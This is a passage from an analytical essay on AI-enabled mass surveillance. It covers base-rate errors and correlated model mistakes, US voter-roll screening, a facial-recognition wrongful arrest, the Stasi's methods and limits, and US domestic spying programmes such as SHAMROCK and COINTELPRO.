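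That is too good to be true. The calculation assumes that each review makes its mistakes independently of the one before. A novelist who researches explosives will probably look suspicious to the second model for the same reason as to the first, and the result gets worse quickly if the models share even some of their mistakes:

| Share of innocent people the second review wrongly passes | Plotters left | Innocent people left | Share of flags that are right |
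|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,670 | 3,300 | 45% |
| 10% | 2,670 | 33,000 | 7.5% |
| 50% | 2,670 | 165,000 | 1.6% |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families answered questions such as whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones. In the main test, all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time. The questions were ambiguous and people often disagree on them too, but the same is true of judging whether somebody's messages are sinister.

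Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors tended to coincide. The overlap varies with the task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), there was no science question that all 52 models got wrong, but every model failed the same 5 per cent or so of the questions in a mathematics test. The science result offers little reassurance to an agency with two reviewers, because two models can share many errors that at least one of 52 avoids.

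A model that reviews its own verdict may also trust it too much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models place more trust in an answer when it appears as their own than when it appears as the user's, including when the answer is wrong. An agency could reduce this bias by hiding where the first verdict came from, but that would not fix bad data. If a broker has attached someone else's phone to Denise Marsh's name, both reviews will start from the same false record.

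### Sorting people by a common trait

Suppose a government wants a list of everyone who has attended a protest, and that 33 million people, or 10 per cent of the population, have done so. Its system is much less accurate than the one for plotters, with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate. It correctly flags 29.7 million people and wrongly flags 14.9 million who have never attended a protest, so two-thirds of its flags are right.

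A government could use a list that is wrong a third of the time to decide whose permit applications to delay, even though no court should accept it as evidence. The base-rate objection is therefore strong against a search for rare plots but weak against political sorting. Anastasopoulos and Lian, the political scientists who raised it against authoritarian AI, were thinking of a regime's real opponents. People who organise resistance may well be rare, but people who dislike the government usually are not.

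The 90 and 5 per cent figures are invented, and a real system's accuracy would depend on the trait. Phone locations and photographs are direct evidence that someone attended a protest. Private opinions leave much less evidence, and a model that guesses them from someone's writing may be little more accurate than a stereotype.

### A screen of 35 million voters

US states recently screened their voter rolls for a rare trait, noncitizenship, using SAVE, the immigration-status system that Homeland Security had expanded. The Texas Tribune (2026), working with ProPublica, reported that seven states with about 35 million registered voters had flagged roughly 4,200 people. Even if every flag had been wrong, the false positive rate would have been about 0.012 per cent, far lower than in the plotter example.

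Many of the flags were wrong. In Texas, more than 5 per cent of the flagged voters in the counties that had checked or sent out notices proved to be citizens, and in some small counties most of them were. Travis County first confirmed 11 of its 97 flagged voters as citizens, then raised the number to 65, according to The Washington Times (2026). Missouri searched only about 6,000 voters whom it already had reason to doubt, but St. Louis County's list still shrank from 691 names to 133 after the state revised it.

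SAVE is an ordinary database search, and its main weakness was old data. People often get a Social Security number before they become citizens, and nobody updates the record. Homeland Security corrected some of the mistakes by adding passport records, which suggests that a state with fuller files would make fewer errors. SAVE's 98 per cent accuracy rate, which a supporter told The Washington Times was good for a government programme, measures how often staff got manual checks right. It doesn't show what share of the flagged voters were noncitizens.

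Before anyone had confirmed the results, Missouri officials told counties to stop flagged voters from voting. When asked whether that was a problem, the secretary of state called it a "good point". Missouri restored the wrongly flagged voters in January 2026, and The Texas Tribune reported that Texas also told counties to reinstate some voters. By March, Homeland Security investigators had received more than 20,000 names from around the country.

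### Invented facts and misplaced confidence

Language models also sometimes invent facts, a mistake that database searches don't make. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4 per cent. The model with the most correct answers, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gets 79 per cent of the questions right, and its net score implies that it gets about 12 per cent wrong and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, attempted an answer to 73 per cent of the questions it did not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

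These questions test what models remember, whereas a surveillance system would be able to read the files. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a test closer to that situation, in which AI agents from six companies answered questions about an invented set of financial documents. They got between 83 and 89 per cent right when given only the relevant documents, and between 68 and 81 per cent when those documents were mixed with irrelevant ones. For most of the agents, adding the irrelevant documents also made each correct answer cost about five to seven times as much. Accuracy was lowest on questions that required five linked look-ups, ranging from 38 to 71 per cent. The test had only 41 questions, and some of its conclusions depend on how strictly the answers are graded. But the version with irrelevant documents is more realistic, because most of a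 person's records are irrelevant to whatever an official wants to know.

An agency could tolerate many errors if the model reliably flagged which answers to doubt. Some models do this fairly well. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two had confidence ratings that matched their results better than the human tester's did. The most accurate model was not the one whose confidence ratings best matched its results.

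A model's ratings of its own confidence can be badly wrong on harder questions. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 choose 100 unsolved mathematical problems that it estimated it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving. Its estimates averaged 62 per cent, but it solved 10 per cent of the problems. Unsolved mathematics is an extreme case, but a model may also have too little evidence to determine what a stranger believes.

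In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three short answers to an exam question about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The teenager had written the most formal one. Fable 5 matched 94 per cent of the answers correctly, but three older or weaker models did no better than chance while reporting average confidence of 73 to 88 per cent. When Lee asked for age estimates without listing the three ages, even the best model placed the teenager correctly only a third of the time. For five of the six models, higher confidence did not mean a better chance of being right. Lee used only three texts and chose them because they defied the stereotype, so the study can't show how common such errors are, but it does show that models can confidently misjudge people whose writing doesn't fit the stereotype for their age.

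Confidence ratings were much more useful in the tests where an agent tried to identify anonymous writers and could look for public facts to confirm a name. There may be no such facts to confirm a person's loyalty.

### Automation bias and a wrongful arrest

Automation bias is people's tendency to treat a computer's output as correct. Language models may make it worse because they present weak evidence in the same confident prose as strong evidence. American intelligence analysts must list their sources so that readers can check them, but Just Security doubts that a model's statements can meet this standard, since the same question may produce different answers. Sánchez proposes attaching the supporting document to each claim. This would help officials who have time to read the document, but those with hundreds of flags to clear by a deadline are less likely to have that time.

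Officials may act on a facial recognition match that proves little, as the case of Angela Lipps shows. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating a bank fraud, and detectives in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case. The West Fargo detectives ran the photograph from a suspect's fake ID through Clearview AI, a facial recognition service that searches more than 60 billion images, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*. It suggested Lipps, who lived in Tennessee, but a fake ID may show the face of someone other than the person carrying it. Fargo's police chief later admitted that Fargo's detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo also searched with the surveillance photographs of the suspect, MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) reports.

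Lipps spent more than five months in custody. She said that she had never visited North Dakota and that bank records showed her in Tennessee when the fraud took place, according to Ratanpal (2026), in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. The authorities eventually dismissed the charges. Her lawsuit says she still has panic attacks and no longer trusts strangers. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported that the city has asked a federal judge to dismiss the suit.

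This case did not involve a language model. The face on the ID may have resembled hers, as Clearview's result indicated, but the detectives drew the wrong conclusion from the resemblance. A search of billions of faces will nearly always find somebody who looks similar, so the match was weak evidence without something else to connect her to Fargo.

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, including that of a man who told police he had been more than 300 miles from the crime. The error rate can't be calculated from these arrests because nobody knows how many searches police ran. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a wrongful-arrest lawsuit to proceed, ruling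 that police may not arrest someone "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". This rule protects people from being arrested on an AI match alone, but people who never learn they are on a list can't sue over it.

### Predictions that nobody can check

Lipps could at least prove where she had been, but someone whom a model flags as a future attacker can't prove that she was never going to attack anyone. As Patel noted in Just Security, nobody can tell whether a flagged person who does nothing was a false alarm or a prevented attack. If an unflagged person attacks, the model may have missed the signs, or there may have been none.

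An agency can still estimate its system's false positive rate quite well, because almost nobody is a plotter and so nearly everyone it flags in a random sample must be innocent. Recall, the share of plotters the system flags, is much harder to measure. The agency can test only on plotters it already knows about, and those it never caught may behave differently. It also can't tell which of the people it flagged were innocent. It could therefore run a bad system for years and count every suspect who never attacked as an attack it had prevented.

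Patel's objection is weaker when the prediction is about something visible. If a model predicts that Denise will attend Thursday's march, an official can look for her there. This would also make a system for tracking protesters easier for a government to build and improve than one for finding terrorists.

### Errors that a repressive state can afford

These errors can be seen as making population-wide screening a waste of money, or as making it more frightening, because the state will use it anyway and innocent people will suffer. Which view is right depends on what the government wants and who bears the consequences of its errors.

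Schneier, in *Why Data Mining Won't Stop Terror*, accepts that automated screening works for problems such as credit-card fraud, where a false alarm leads to no more than a phone call to the customer. When a democratic police force investigates an innocent person, it loses an officer's time and may have to pay damages. A repressive government can avoid both by skipping the investigation and denying the person a remedy. Elsewhere, Schneier sees the base-rate fallacy behind the internment of Japanese-Americans during the Second World War, when the US government locked up a whole group on the theory that some of its members might be disloyal, and the false alarms did not stop the policy. *Probabilistic mistakes kill (possibly many innocents)* (2016) makes the same complaint about SKYNET, an American programme that used machine learning to label people as terrorists, where a mistake could get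 someone killed.

A government can also intimidate people with an imprecise list. In the protest example, a third of the flagged people never attended a protest. But someone who protests has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 5 per cent for someone who stays at home. If the government punishes everyone on the list, staying at home is still much safer. That advantage would disappear only if the false positive rate came close to the recall.

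A government would still struggle to act on the results. The protest list has about 45 million names, or 13.5 per cent of the population, while the Chinese police's two main watch lists cover slightly under 1 per cent of China's population. No state could send officers to watch so many people, and arresting them all could provoke the revolt it feared. A government could more easily use penalties that need few staff, such as refusing a passport or a public-sector job, and reserve its officers for the few thousand people it most wanted to stop.

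## What the Stasi could and could not do with human informers

East Germany came closer than almost any other state to having enough people to watch everyone. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, is therefore a good test of step 3, the claim that the labour of linking and reading records was what limited their use. If the claim is right, more people reading the records would have closed most of the gaps in what the Stasi knew.

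### Staff and informers

When the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff in a country of some 16 million people, or 5.7 for every thousand inhabitants. At the same ratio, the United States would have about 1.9 million secret police. The Stasi figure includes some 13,000 soldiers, as well as bodyguards and passport inspectors, so not all of the staff were spying.

The Stasi also used informers, ordinary citizens who kept their jobs and secretly reported on the people around them. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gave the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs's estimate of 189,000 informers, or 11.8 per thousand inhabitants. Staff and informers together made up about one person in 57.

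Other counts are lower. Zwie-Gespräch (1994), a periodical about the Stasi's legacy, put the number of informers in 1988 at 109,281. Much of the gap depends on who counts as an informer. A reader on the Stasi from the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives, lists about 33,000 helpers who were openly loyal to the state and another 30,000 people who mainly lent the Stasi a flat, a telephone or a letterbox.

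Fewer than 4,000 informers had the job of getting close to people the Stasi considered enemies. One of them was Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who later led one of the new parties of 1989. According to Gieseke, West Germany's chancellor learned five days before East Germany's first free election that Schnur, an election ally, was a long-time informer.

### From a report to a file

Suppose a machinist in Leipzig tells a workmate that he wants to leave for the West. The remark could reach the Stasi and affect his life as follows:

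1. The workmate, who is an informer, meets his case officer in a borrowed flat and repeats the remark. About 12,000 officers ran informers, with nine each on average.
2. The officer looks the machinist up in the card indexes and adds the report to his file, or opens one.
3. If the officer wants to know more, he gives the machinist's address to the department that opens mail and his telephone number to the one that taps calls. He may also tell other informers to befriend him.
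4. The Stasi decides what to do. It may simply keep the report, or it may have the factory refuse the machinist a promotion, keep his daughter out of university, or arrest him.

Punishing the daughter would not have been unusual. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019), an economic study of the Stasi's effects, reports that relatives of dissidents regularly got into trouble too.

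The postal service had to hand over all mail to the Stasi before delivering it, as a chart from the Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt shows. Stasi staff in postal uniforms filtered it in all 15 regional sorting offices, according to Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records. They picked out letters by address, handwriting or outward appearance, steamed them open, copied what looked useful and tried to return them to the post within twelve hours. In the 1980s they also took cash and valuables worth tens of millions of marks. Telephone taps, by contrast, were always aimed at a particular person or number.

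Most of this interception was illegal even under East German law, but the law gave people little protection. The Stasi was itself an official investigating authority, and in practice it could veto the appointment of the prosecutors and judges who handled its cases.

### Zersetzung

Arresting dissidents brought foreign criticism at a time when East Germany wanted better relations with the West. From the 1970s the Stasi therefore relied more on Zersetzung ("decomposition"), covert psychological harassment that wore opponents down without a trial. Officers studied a person's habits and weaknesses, then arranged failures at work, spread rumours, or turned friends and relatives against the person. Sometimes they broke into a flat and moved the furniture, so that the occupant began to doubt their own sanity. Victims often had no idea that the Stasi was responsible, and some had breakdowns or killed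 themselves.

Good information made this more effective, because a rumour is easier to believe when part of it is true. Some of it came from people very close to the victim, such as the peace activist Vera Lengsfeld's husband, who was an informer. Informers in opposition groups also tried to divide and paralyse the people they reported on.

This took a lot of work for each victim. Officers had to devise a plan for that person, brief the informers and enter the flat, and they often needed help from an employer or a university. The Stasi could do this to people it considered important opponents, but not to everyone who grumbled about the government.

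### How many people the Stasi watched

The Stasi kept files on about 5.6 million people, according to the encyclopedia article *Stasi Records Agency*. That equals 35 per cent of East Germany's population in 1989, but a smaller share of living East Germans had files, because the files had built up over forty years and also covered West Germans and people who had died.

Far fewer people can have been under close watch. If each of the 12,000 case officers could follow five people closely while running nine informers, the Stasi could have watched 60,000 people closely, or 0.4 per cent of the population. The five is a guess, but even if the figure was 25, about 98 per cent of East Germans would not have been closely watched. The Chinese police's two main watch lists cover a similar share of China's population.

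Many East Germans thought the Stasi was watching them more closely than it was. According to the historian Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on interception in the Bundesarchiv's reader, people took clicks on the line and late letters as signs of surveillance, often wrongly. In one joke, a man asks why the authorities have taken away his telephone and is told that he slandered the Stasi by repeatedly saying on the phone that it was tapping him. This belief helped the Stasi, because people who thought someone was listening were careful even when nobody was.

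### What limited the Stasi

The strongest evidence that the Stasi was short of labour comes from telephone surveillance. In the late 1980s it could have tapped at most 4,000 domestic calls at once, but Polzin writes that it had far too few staff to analyse them. Listening to 4,000 lines around the clock would have taken about 16,800 people working 40 hours a week, and the department responsible had just over 1,000.

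Letters were a similar problem. According to an internal Stasi thesis, one employee read about 800 a day, or one every 36 seconds in an eight-hour shift, a pace Polzin doubts anybody could have sustained. The machines in the Leipzig district could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift. If all 15 districts had matched that, the Stasi could have opened about one letter per thousand inhabitants each shift, but it didn't have the staff to read so many. It grew from 12,000 staff in 1954 to 52,000 in 1973 and still could not keep up.

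Keeping records on paper made the shortage worse. The Stasi used computers, but it left behind 111 kilometres of records and about 41 million index cards, according to visitBerlin. The cards came from some 5,700 indexes, according to the Stasi Records Archive's *About the Archives*. The central files were arranged by person, so an officer could look up a name. But finding everyone who had complained about the price of coffee would probably have required reading an impossible number of reports.

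Having more people to read the informers' reports would not have made the informers reliable. The Stasi dropped some as unproductive. Others quit, especially in the 1980s, often by telling a friend or pastor that they were informing, which made them useless as spies. About half of the informers belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5 per cent of adults, and people who disliked the party were unlikely to confide in its members.

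People also hid their opinions. In the same reader, the historian Bernd Florath argues that a state that punishes open disagreement deprives itself of reliable information. The Stasi sent informers to pubs and family parties to learn what people really thought, but fear of these informers made many people say even less. Many were likely to be just as guarded in their letters, so a language model that read every letter would have missed their opinions too, unless it could infer what they had never expressed. Amodei expects more advanced AI to be able to do this.

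Step 3 therefore holds for letters, telephone calls and files. But labour was not the Stasi's only limit, and faster reading would have helped little with people who kept quiet.

### Why the Stasi did not save the regime

In June 1953 the Stasi failed to warn the party of a nationwide uprising, and Soviet tanks put it down. When the government closed the border with West Berlin in August 1961, the Stasi was ready. Its staff stood at stations and crossings, reported on the public mood several times a day, and quickly arrested people who protested. By 1989 it had informers inside the opposition, some in leading positions, but the regime still fell. The regime had much better information in 1989 than in 1953, when it survived, which suggests that force mattered more than knowledge.

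One of several explanations for why the regime did not use that force in 1989 is economic. In the Bundesarchiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Walter Süß describes an informal bargain in which people obeyed and the party improved their standard of living. By the 1980s the party could no longer afford these improvements. In 1981 East German industry spent 2.5 million East German marks to earn one million West German marks from exports, and by 1988 it needed 4.2 million. The government borrowed abroad to cover the gap. Süß thinks the Stasi could not contain the political effects for ever while the causes remained, and that many of its officers knew this.

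Another explanation is that the Soviet Union stopped protecting its allies. In 1980 Erich Honecker, East Germany's leader, urged action against the protest movement in Poland, arguing that force had worked in 1953, 1956 and 1968. But in December 1981 the Soviet leadership decided against sending troops and instead gave Poland economic aid, partly by cutting East Germany's oil supplies by two million tonnes. In 1989, under Mikhail Gorbachev, Soviet soldiers in East Germany stayed in their barracks.

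The regime's officials were also less willing to use violence. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the armed units the government had assembled let them pass. Süß writes that changes within the security apparatus helped rule out a violent solution. Even Erich Mielke, who had run the Stasi since 1957, was by then recommending options he had condemned as capitulation when Poland's leaders considered them eight years earlier.

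These explanations are compatible, since officers have less reason to open fire on behalf of a government that is running out of money and has lost its protector. None of them depends on the Stasi having too few readers. A better-informed Stasi might have broken up the opposition groups earlier. It still could not have repaid the foreign debt or stopped Hungary from opening its border with Austria, through which tens of thousands of East Germans left that autumn.

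East Germany's collapse is weak evidence against step 6, the claim that such control would be hard to undo. The state depended on a foreign power more than China or the United States does. It also lasted forty years, probably with the Stasi's help.

### The damage to trust and work

The effects of surveillance outlasted the Stasi. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) found that East Germans from areas with more informers were less trusting and economically worse off after reunification.

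A simple comparison would have been misleading, because the Stasi did not place its informers at random. In the raw data, people from counties with more informers were actually slightly more trusting. The researchers therefore used a peculiarity of the system. East Berlin decided almost all policy for the whole country, but the Stasi's district offices chose for themselves how heavily to rely on informers. Two neighbouring counties on either side of a district border could therefore be alike in most ways and still have different numbers of informers. In simplified form, the comparison was:

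Outcome = α + β × informer density + controls + county-pair effect + error

Here β is the effect of a higher density of informers, and the county-pair effect removes whatever the two neighbours have in common. One county might still have had more informers for reasons of its own, such as a lively opposition. The researchers therefore used the average informer density in the rest of the county's district as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the number of informers but should not affect the outcome in any other way. They used it to predict the county's own density, then estimated β from the prediction instead of the actual density.

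The outcomes came from a household survey that has included East Germans since June 1990. Informers who actively spied made up 0.38 per cent of the average county's population, with a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points, or about 1.4 informers per thousand people. The 2019 version gives these estimates for an increase of that size:

| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect of about 1.4 more informers per thousand people |
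|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.1 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Share of time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Probability of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower |
| Education | 0.28 years less |

More than 1.5 million people have seen their own files since 1992, according to the Bundesarchiv's *Stasi Records Archive*, and many discovered who had betrayed them. Those discoveries alone could have destroyed a lot of trust. But turnout in the 1990 elections was already lower in the more heavily watched counties, so at least some of the damage came before people read their files. The effects were smaller for the children of the people first surveyed, which suggests that the damage may eventually fade.

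The results depend heavily on the method, since the effect on trust changes from positive to negative when neighbouring counties are compared and controls are added. District borders also made only a modest difference to the share of informers in the population. Neighbouring counties in different districts differed by 0.149 percentage points on average, compared with 0.121 for neighbours in the same district. The analysis covered only 14 districts, and the self-employment result narrowly missed the usual thresholds for statistical significance in two stricter tests.

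Lichter and colleagues also roughly estimated that Stasi surveillance could explain up to about half of the income gap between East and West Germany. This is much less convincing, because it requires a guess about a county with no informers, and even the least watched county in the data had about one informer for every 800 people. Central planning had also done a lot of economic damage.

An earlier version of the paper, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2016), suggested that the effects did not depend on the surveillance technology. By 2019 the researchers thought that electronic surveillance would probably do less harm to trust between people, though it could still damage trust in institutions. The later view is more plausible, because someone who learns that the government bought her phone's location history has a reason to distrust the government and the app, but not the people she knows.

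### What software could take over

After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers, argued that the American government now had surveillance powers that the Stasi "could scarcely have dreamed of" (quoted in Spiekermann 2014, *The Stasi and the HV A*). The remark fairly describes how much a modern agency can collect, but much of the Stasi's work began after it had the information.

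| Stasi task | What software could do | What people would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading letters and listening to calls | Transcribe, read and summarise them | Get access, and check important findings |
| Searching the files | Search every index at once, by meaning as well as by name | Correct false or outdated records |
| Reporting private conversations | Read messages, or transcribe what a hacked phone picks up | Listen where there is no device |
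| Recruiting informers | Suggest candidates and ways to approach them | Win their trust and keep them loyal |
| Zersetzung | Write rumours, forge letters and run false online accounts | Enter flats, and get employers to cooperate |
| Arresting and imprisoning people | Choose targets and draft the paperwork | Make the arrests, judge the cases and guard the prisoners |

The change would be greatest in the first two rows. If all 4,000 tapped lines had been busy day and night, they would have produced roughly 860 million words a day. A cheap language model could process that many words for about $110 at the price assumed earlier, not counting transcription.

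The departments that opened mail, tapped telephones and intercepted radio and cross-border calls employed only about 5,900 people, or 6.5 per cent of the Stasi's staff. Replacing all of them with software would have saved little labour, but it would have greatly widened the Stasi's coverage by letting it analyse every call it could record.

Software could replace some informers as well. Many informers reported the kind of remarks that people now write in group chats or on forums, where a state can read them if it gets past any encryption. A false online account can also join a group and ask questions, as in James Ball's scenario of FBI personas among protesters. Such an account would be much less useful for learning what people say at a family party, and it could not easily earn the trust people give a friend of twenty years.

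AI might change Zersetzung more than it changes recruitment. The Stasi had to plan each campaign by hand. A language model could read a person's messages, look for a strained marriage or an old quarrel, and write hundreds of false messages to exploit it. A rumour from an unknown account is probably less damaging than one from a colleague, but a government could spread far more rumours with far fewer officers.

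Intimidation is harder to automate because it depends on what happens to people who ignore a threat. East Germans feared the Stasi because it could take away their jobs, university places or freedom. A modern state could impose some penalties automatically, without asking a manager or a dean to cooperate. It would still need officers, judges and guards to put someone in prison, unless machines eventually replaced some of them, as Amodei fears.

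## Domestic spying in the United States before language models

East Germany had no independent courts or free press, so the Stasi is a poor test of whether such institutions can restrain a government. The United States had both, along with contested elections, and its agencies still spied on many people who had broken no law. These cases are relevant to step 5, the claim that some governments will use surveillance for control and that institutions will not reliably stop them. They also offer some evidence on step 3.

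Most of the evidence on the older programmes comes from the Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the Senate in 1975 and 1976 under Senator Frank Church. Its *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) concluded that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had let agencies handle "essentially political intelligence", and that some had encouraged it.

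### SHAMROCK and the watch lists

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram. In August 1945 the Army asked the telegraph companies to keep supplying copies in peacetime, and the companies' lawyers advised them to refuse. The Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* reports that ITT refused at first, but reconsidered when the Army suggested that ITT would not want to be the only company holding out. The NSA inherited the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, in 1952. RCA Global and ITT handed over virtually all their international telegrams, and Western Union handed over some. The companies apparently never asked whether the agency was reading their American customers' messages.

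For more than a decade the NSA could make little use of those messages. They arrived on microfilm and paper tape, and staff sorted them by hand to pick out foreign traffic. Several witnesses told the committee that there were probably too many to select by content. Then RCA switched to magnetic tape, and by 1964 the NSA could search its telegrams electronically for names on a watch list. This is good evidence for step 3, because the agency already had the telegrams and lacked only a quick way to search them. In the programme's last years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. If each had 50 words, a cheap language model could read a month's worth for about a dollar at the price assumed earlier.

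The NSA began searching systematically for American dissenters in October 1967, when the Army, under pressure from the White House, the FBI and the attorney general, asked it whether foreign governments were directing the civil rights and antiwar movements. Over the next six years, agencies put about 1,200 American names on the watch list for civil disturbances, roughly 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports without its name on them. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the protesters. The technology had been ready for three years before anyone used it this way, which suggests that political motive mattered as much as capacity.

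The NSA dropped the watch lists of Americans in 1973, after the Justice Department came across them during a criminal case and questioned whether they were legal. The defence secretary ordered an end to SHAMROCK in May 1975. The NSA explained that the telegrams were no longer valuable and the risk of exposure had grown. In the CIA's *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, one of the committee's investigators describes the first attempts to get past the NSA's defences as "fruitless, sometimes comical". The investigators took months to piece the story together.

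### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI went beyond collecting information and ran five programmes, together called COINTELPRO (from "counterintelligence program"), to disrupt the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, white supremacist groups, Black organisations and the New Left. According to the Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), nobody at the bureau could define the New Left except as "more or less an attitude". Headquarters approved 2,370 actions, or about three a week. Agents wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired and falsely labelled members of violent groups as police informers. Hoping to provoke retaliation, agents also sent the leader of a Chicago street gang a letter saying that the Black Panthers planned to have him killed.

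These methods had much in common with the Stasi's Zersetzung. One FBI field office reported that its letter accusing an activist of infidelity had "contributed very strongly" to the end of her marriage.

The best-known target was Martin Luther King. After his "I have a dream" speech in August 1963, the FBI's domestic intelligence division called him the "most dangerous and effective Negro leader in the country". Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and used details of his private life to try to discredit him with churches, universities, reporters and foreign leaders. They also mailed him a recording from those rooms with a note, which King and his advisers understood as a threat to release the recording unless he killed himself.

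COINTELPRO is stronger evidence for step 5 than for step 3. In a random sample of the FBI's domestic intelligence cases, 83 per cent involved informers and only 5 per cent involved electronic surveillance, so faster reading would not have changed most of them much. The campaign against King needed a few microphones and officials willing to use the recordings, but it did not require watching a whole population.

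Some of the institutions that should have stopped the FBI did not know what it was doing, and others did not try to find out. One former attorney general testified that he had been too busy to know, and another testified that he could not have stopped the bureau anyway. William Sullivan, who ran its intelligence division for ten years, said he had never heard anyone there ask whether a plan was lawful. The programme had started partly because Supreme Court rulings made it very hard to prosecute communists for their beliefs, and frustrated FBI officials turned to secret methods instead.

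In March 1971 burglars broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent the files they stole to newspapers and members of Congress. The FBI closed COINTELPRO the next month. The bureau's wider hunt for subversives included more than 500,000 investigations between 1960 and 1974, but after 1957 the government prosecuted nobody under the main laws that were supposed to justify them.

### The Army's files on protesters

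The Army's programme, CONUS Intel (for "continental US"), had about 1,500 agents and files on at least 100,000 Americans, according to Just Security. Its official purpose was to help the Army prepare for riots, but its agents went to a Halloween party for schoolchildren in Washington, because they thought a local dissident might be there, and to a priests' conference on birth control. An Army history quoted by Free Government Information says that agents also gathered details of people's finances, psychiatric records and sex lives. A 1972 report from the Senate Judiciary Committee called the monitoring "of no practical value to military commanders" dealing with unrest.

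Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, exposed the programme in a magazine article in January 1970. Baskir (1974), who was chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee that investigated the programme, describes the aftermath in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance*. The Army sent worried members of Congress a long, reassuring letter, and most of them lost interest, but Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, who chaired the subcommittee, did not. That December a former sergeant, John O'Brien, said that the Army had targeted about 800 people in Illinois alone, including Senator Adlai Stevenson. The secretary of the Army flatly denied that the Army had investigated Stevenson's political activities, but two months later the Army admitted that it had found a file on him.

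In 1970 the Army issued new limits on its domestic spying, and public hearings followed in early 1971. But Baskir reports that senior intelligence officers saw the affair as a passing "flap" and expected to resume the spying once it was over. They were partly right. In December 2005 NBC News revealed that TALON, a Pentagon database of possible threats to military bases, included reports on dozens of antiwar meetings and protests. The Pentagon closed the database in 2007.

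Other agencies kept files too. The table compares the largest collections with the population of the United States in 1970, about 205 million.

| Files | Size | Equivalent share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| CIA index from opened mail, 1953–73 | Nearly 1.5 million names | 0.7% |
| FBI headquarters' domestic intelligence files | More than 500,000 files | 0.24% |
| CIA index from Operation CHAOS, on protest movements, 1967–73 | About 300,000 people | 0.15% |
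| Army files, mid-1960s to 1971 | About 100,000 people | 0.05% |
| FBI list of people to round up in a national emergency | At least 26,000 people | 0.01% |

These add up to less than 1.2 per cent. The total is rough, because one FBI file often covered several people and many people must have appeared in more than one collection. But the Stasi's files covered the equivalent of 35 per cent of East Germany's population. American agencies treated some of their targets much as the Stasi did, but they had records on a far smaller share of the population.

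### The National Data Center and Total Information Awareness

Americans have also objected to surveillance systems before the government built them. In 1965 a committee of economists and other social scientists proposed a National Data Center to bring together the statistics that federal agencies kept separately. They wanted it for research, not policing, but useful research would often require linking one agency's records on a person or household to another's, and critics saw that officials could use the same links to compile dossiers. Congressman Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings in 1966, newspapers took up the story, and the government dropped the plan within a few years.

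Agencies went on computerising their own files. By 1974 Ervin's subcommittee had counted 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, about six for every American. The Privacy Act of that year limited how agencies could share these records, with many exceptions, and from the late 1970s the government compared welfare rolls with payrolls to look for fraud. The objectors had therefore made it much harder for the government to combine its records, though they had not stopped it from collecting them. That obstacle lasted, with gaps, for almost sixty years, until President Trump's executive order of March 2025.

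Total Information Awareness was much closer to what people now fear from language models. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the project after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The idea was that terrorists preparing an attack would leave traces in ordinary transactions, such as plane tickets, visas, rented cars and chemical purchases, and that software could find the pattern in databases that agencies and companies already held. John Poindexter, a retired admiral, headed the project. He had been convicted over the Iran-Contra affair, a secret arms deal in the 1980s, but an appeals court had overturned his convictions. The project's logo showed an eye on top of a pyramid, looking over the globe. In November 2002 the columnist William Safire warned New York Times readers that the government would build a file on each of them.

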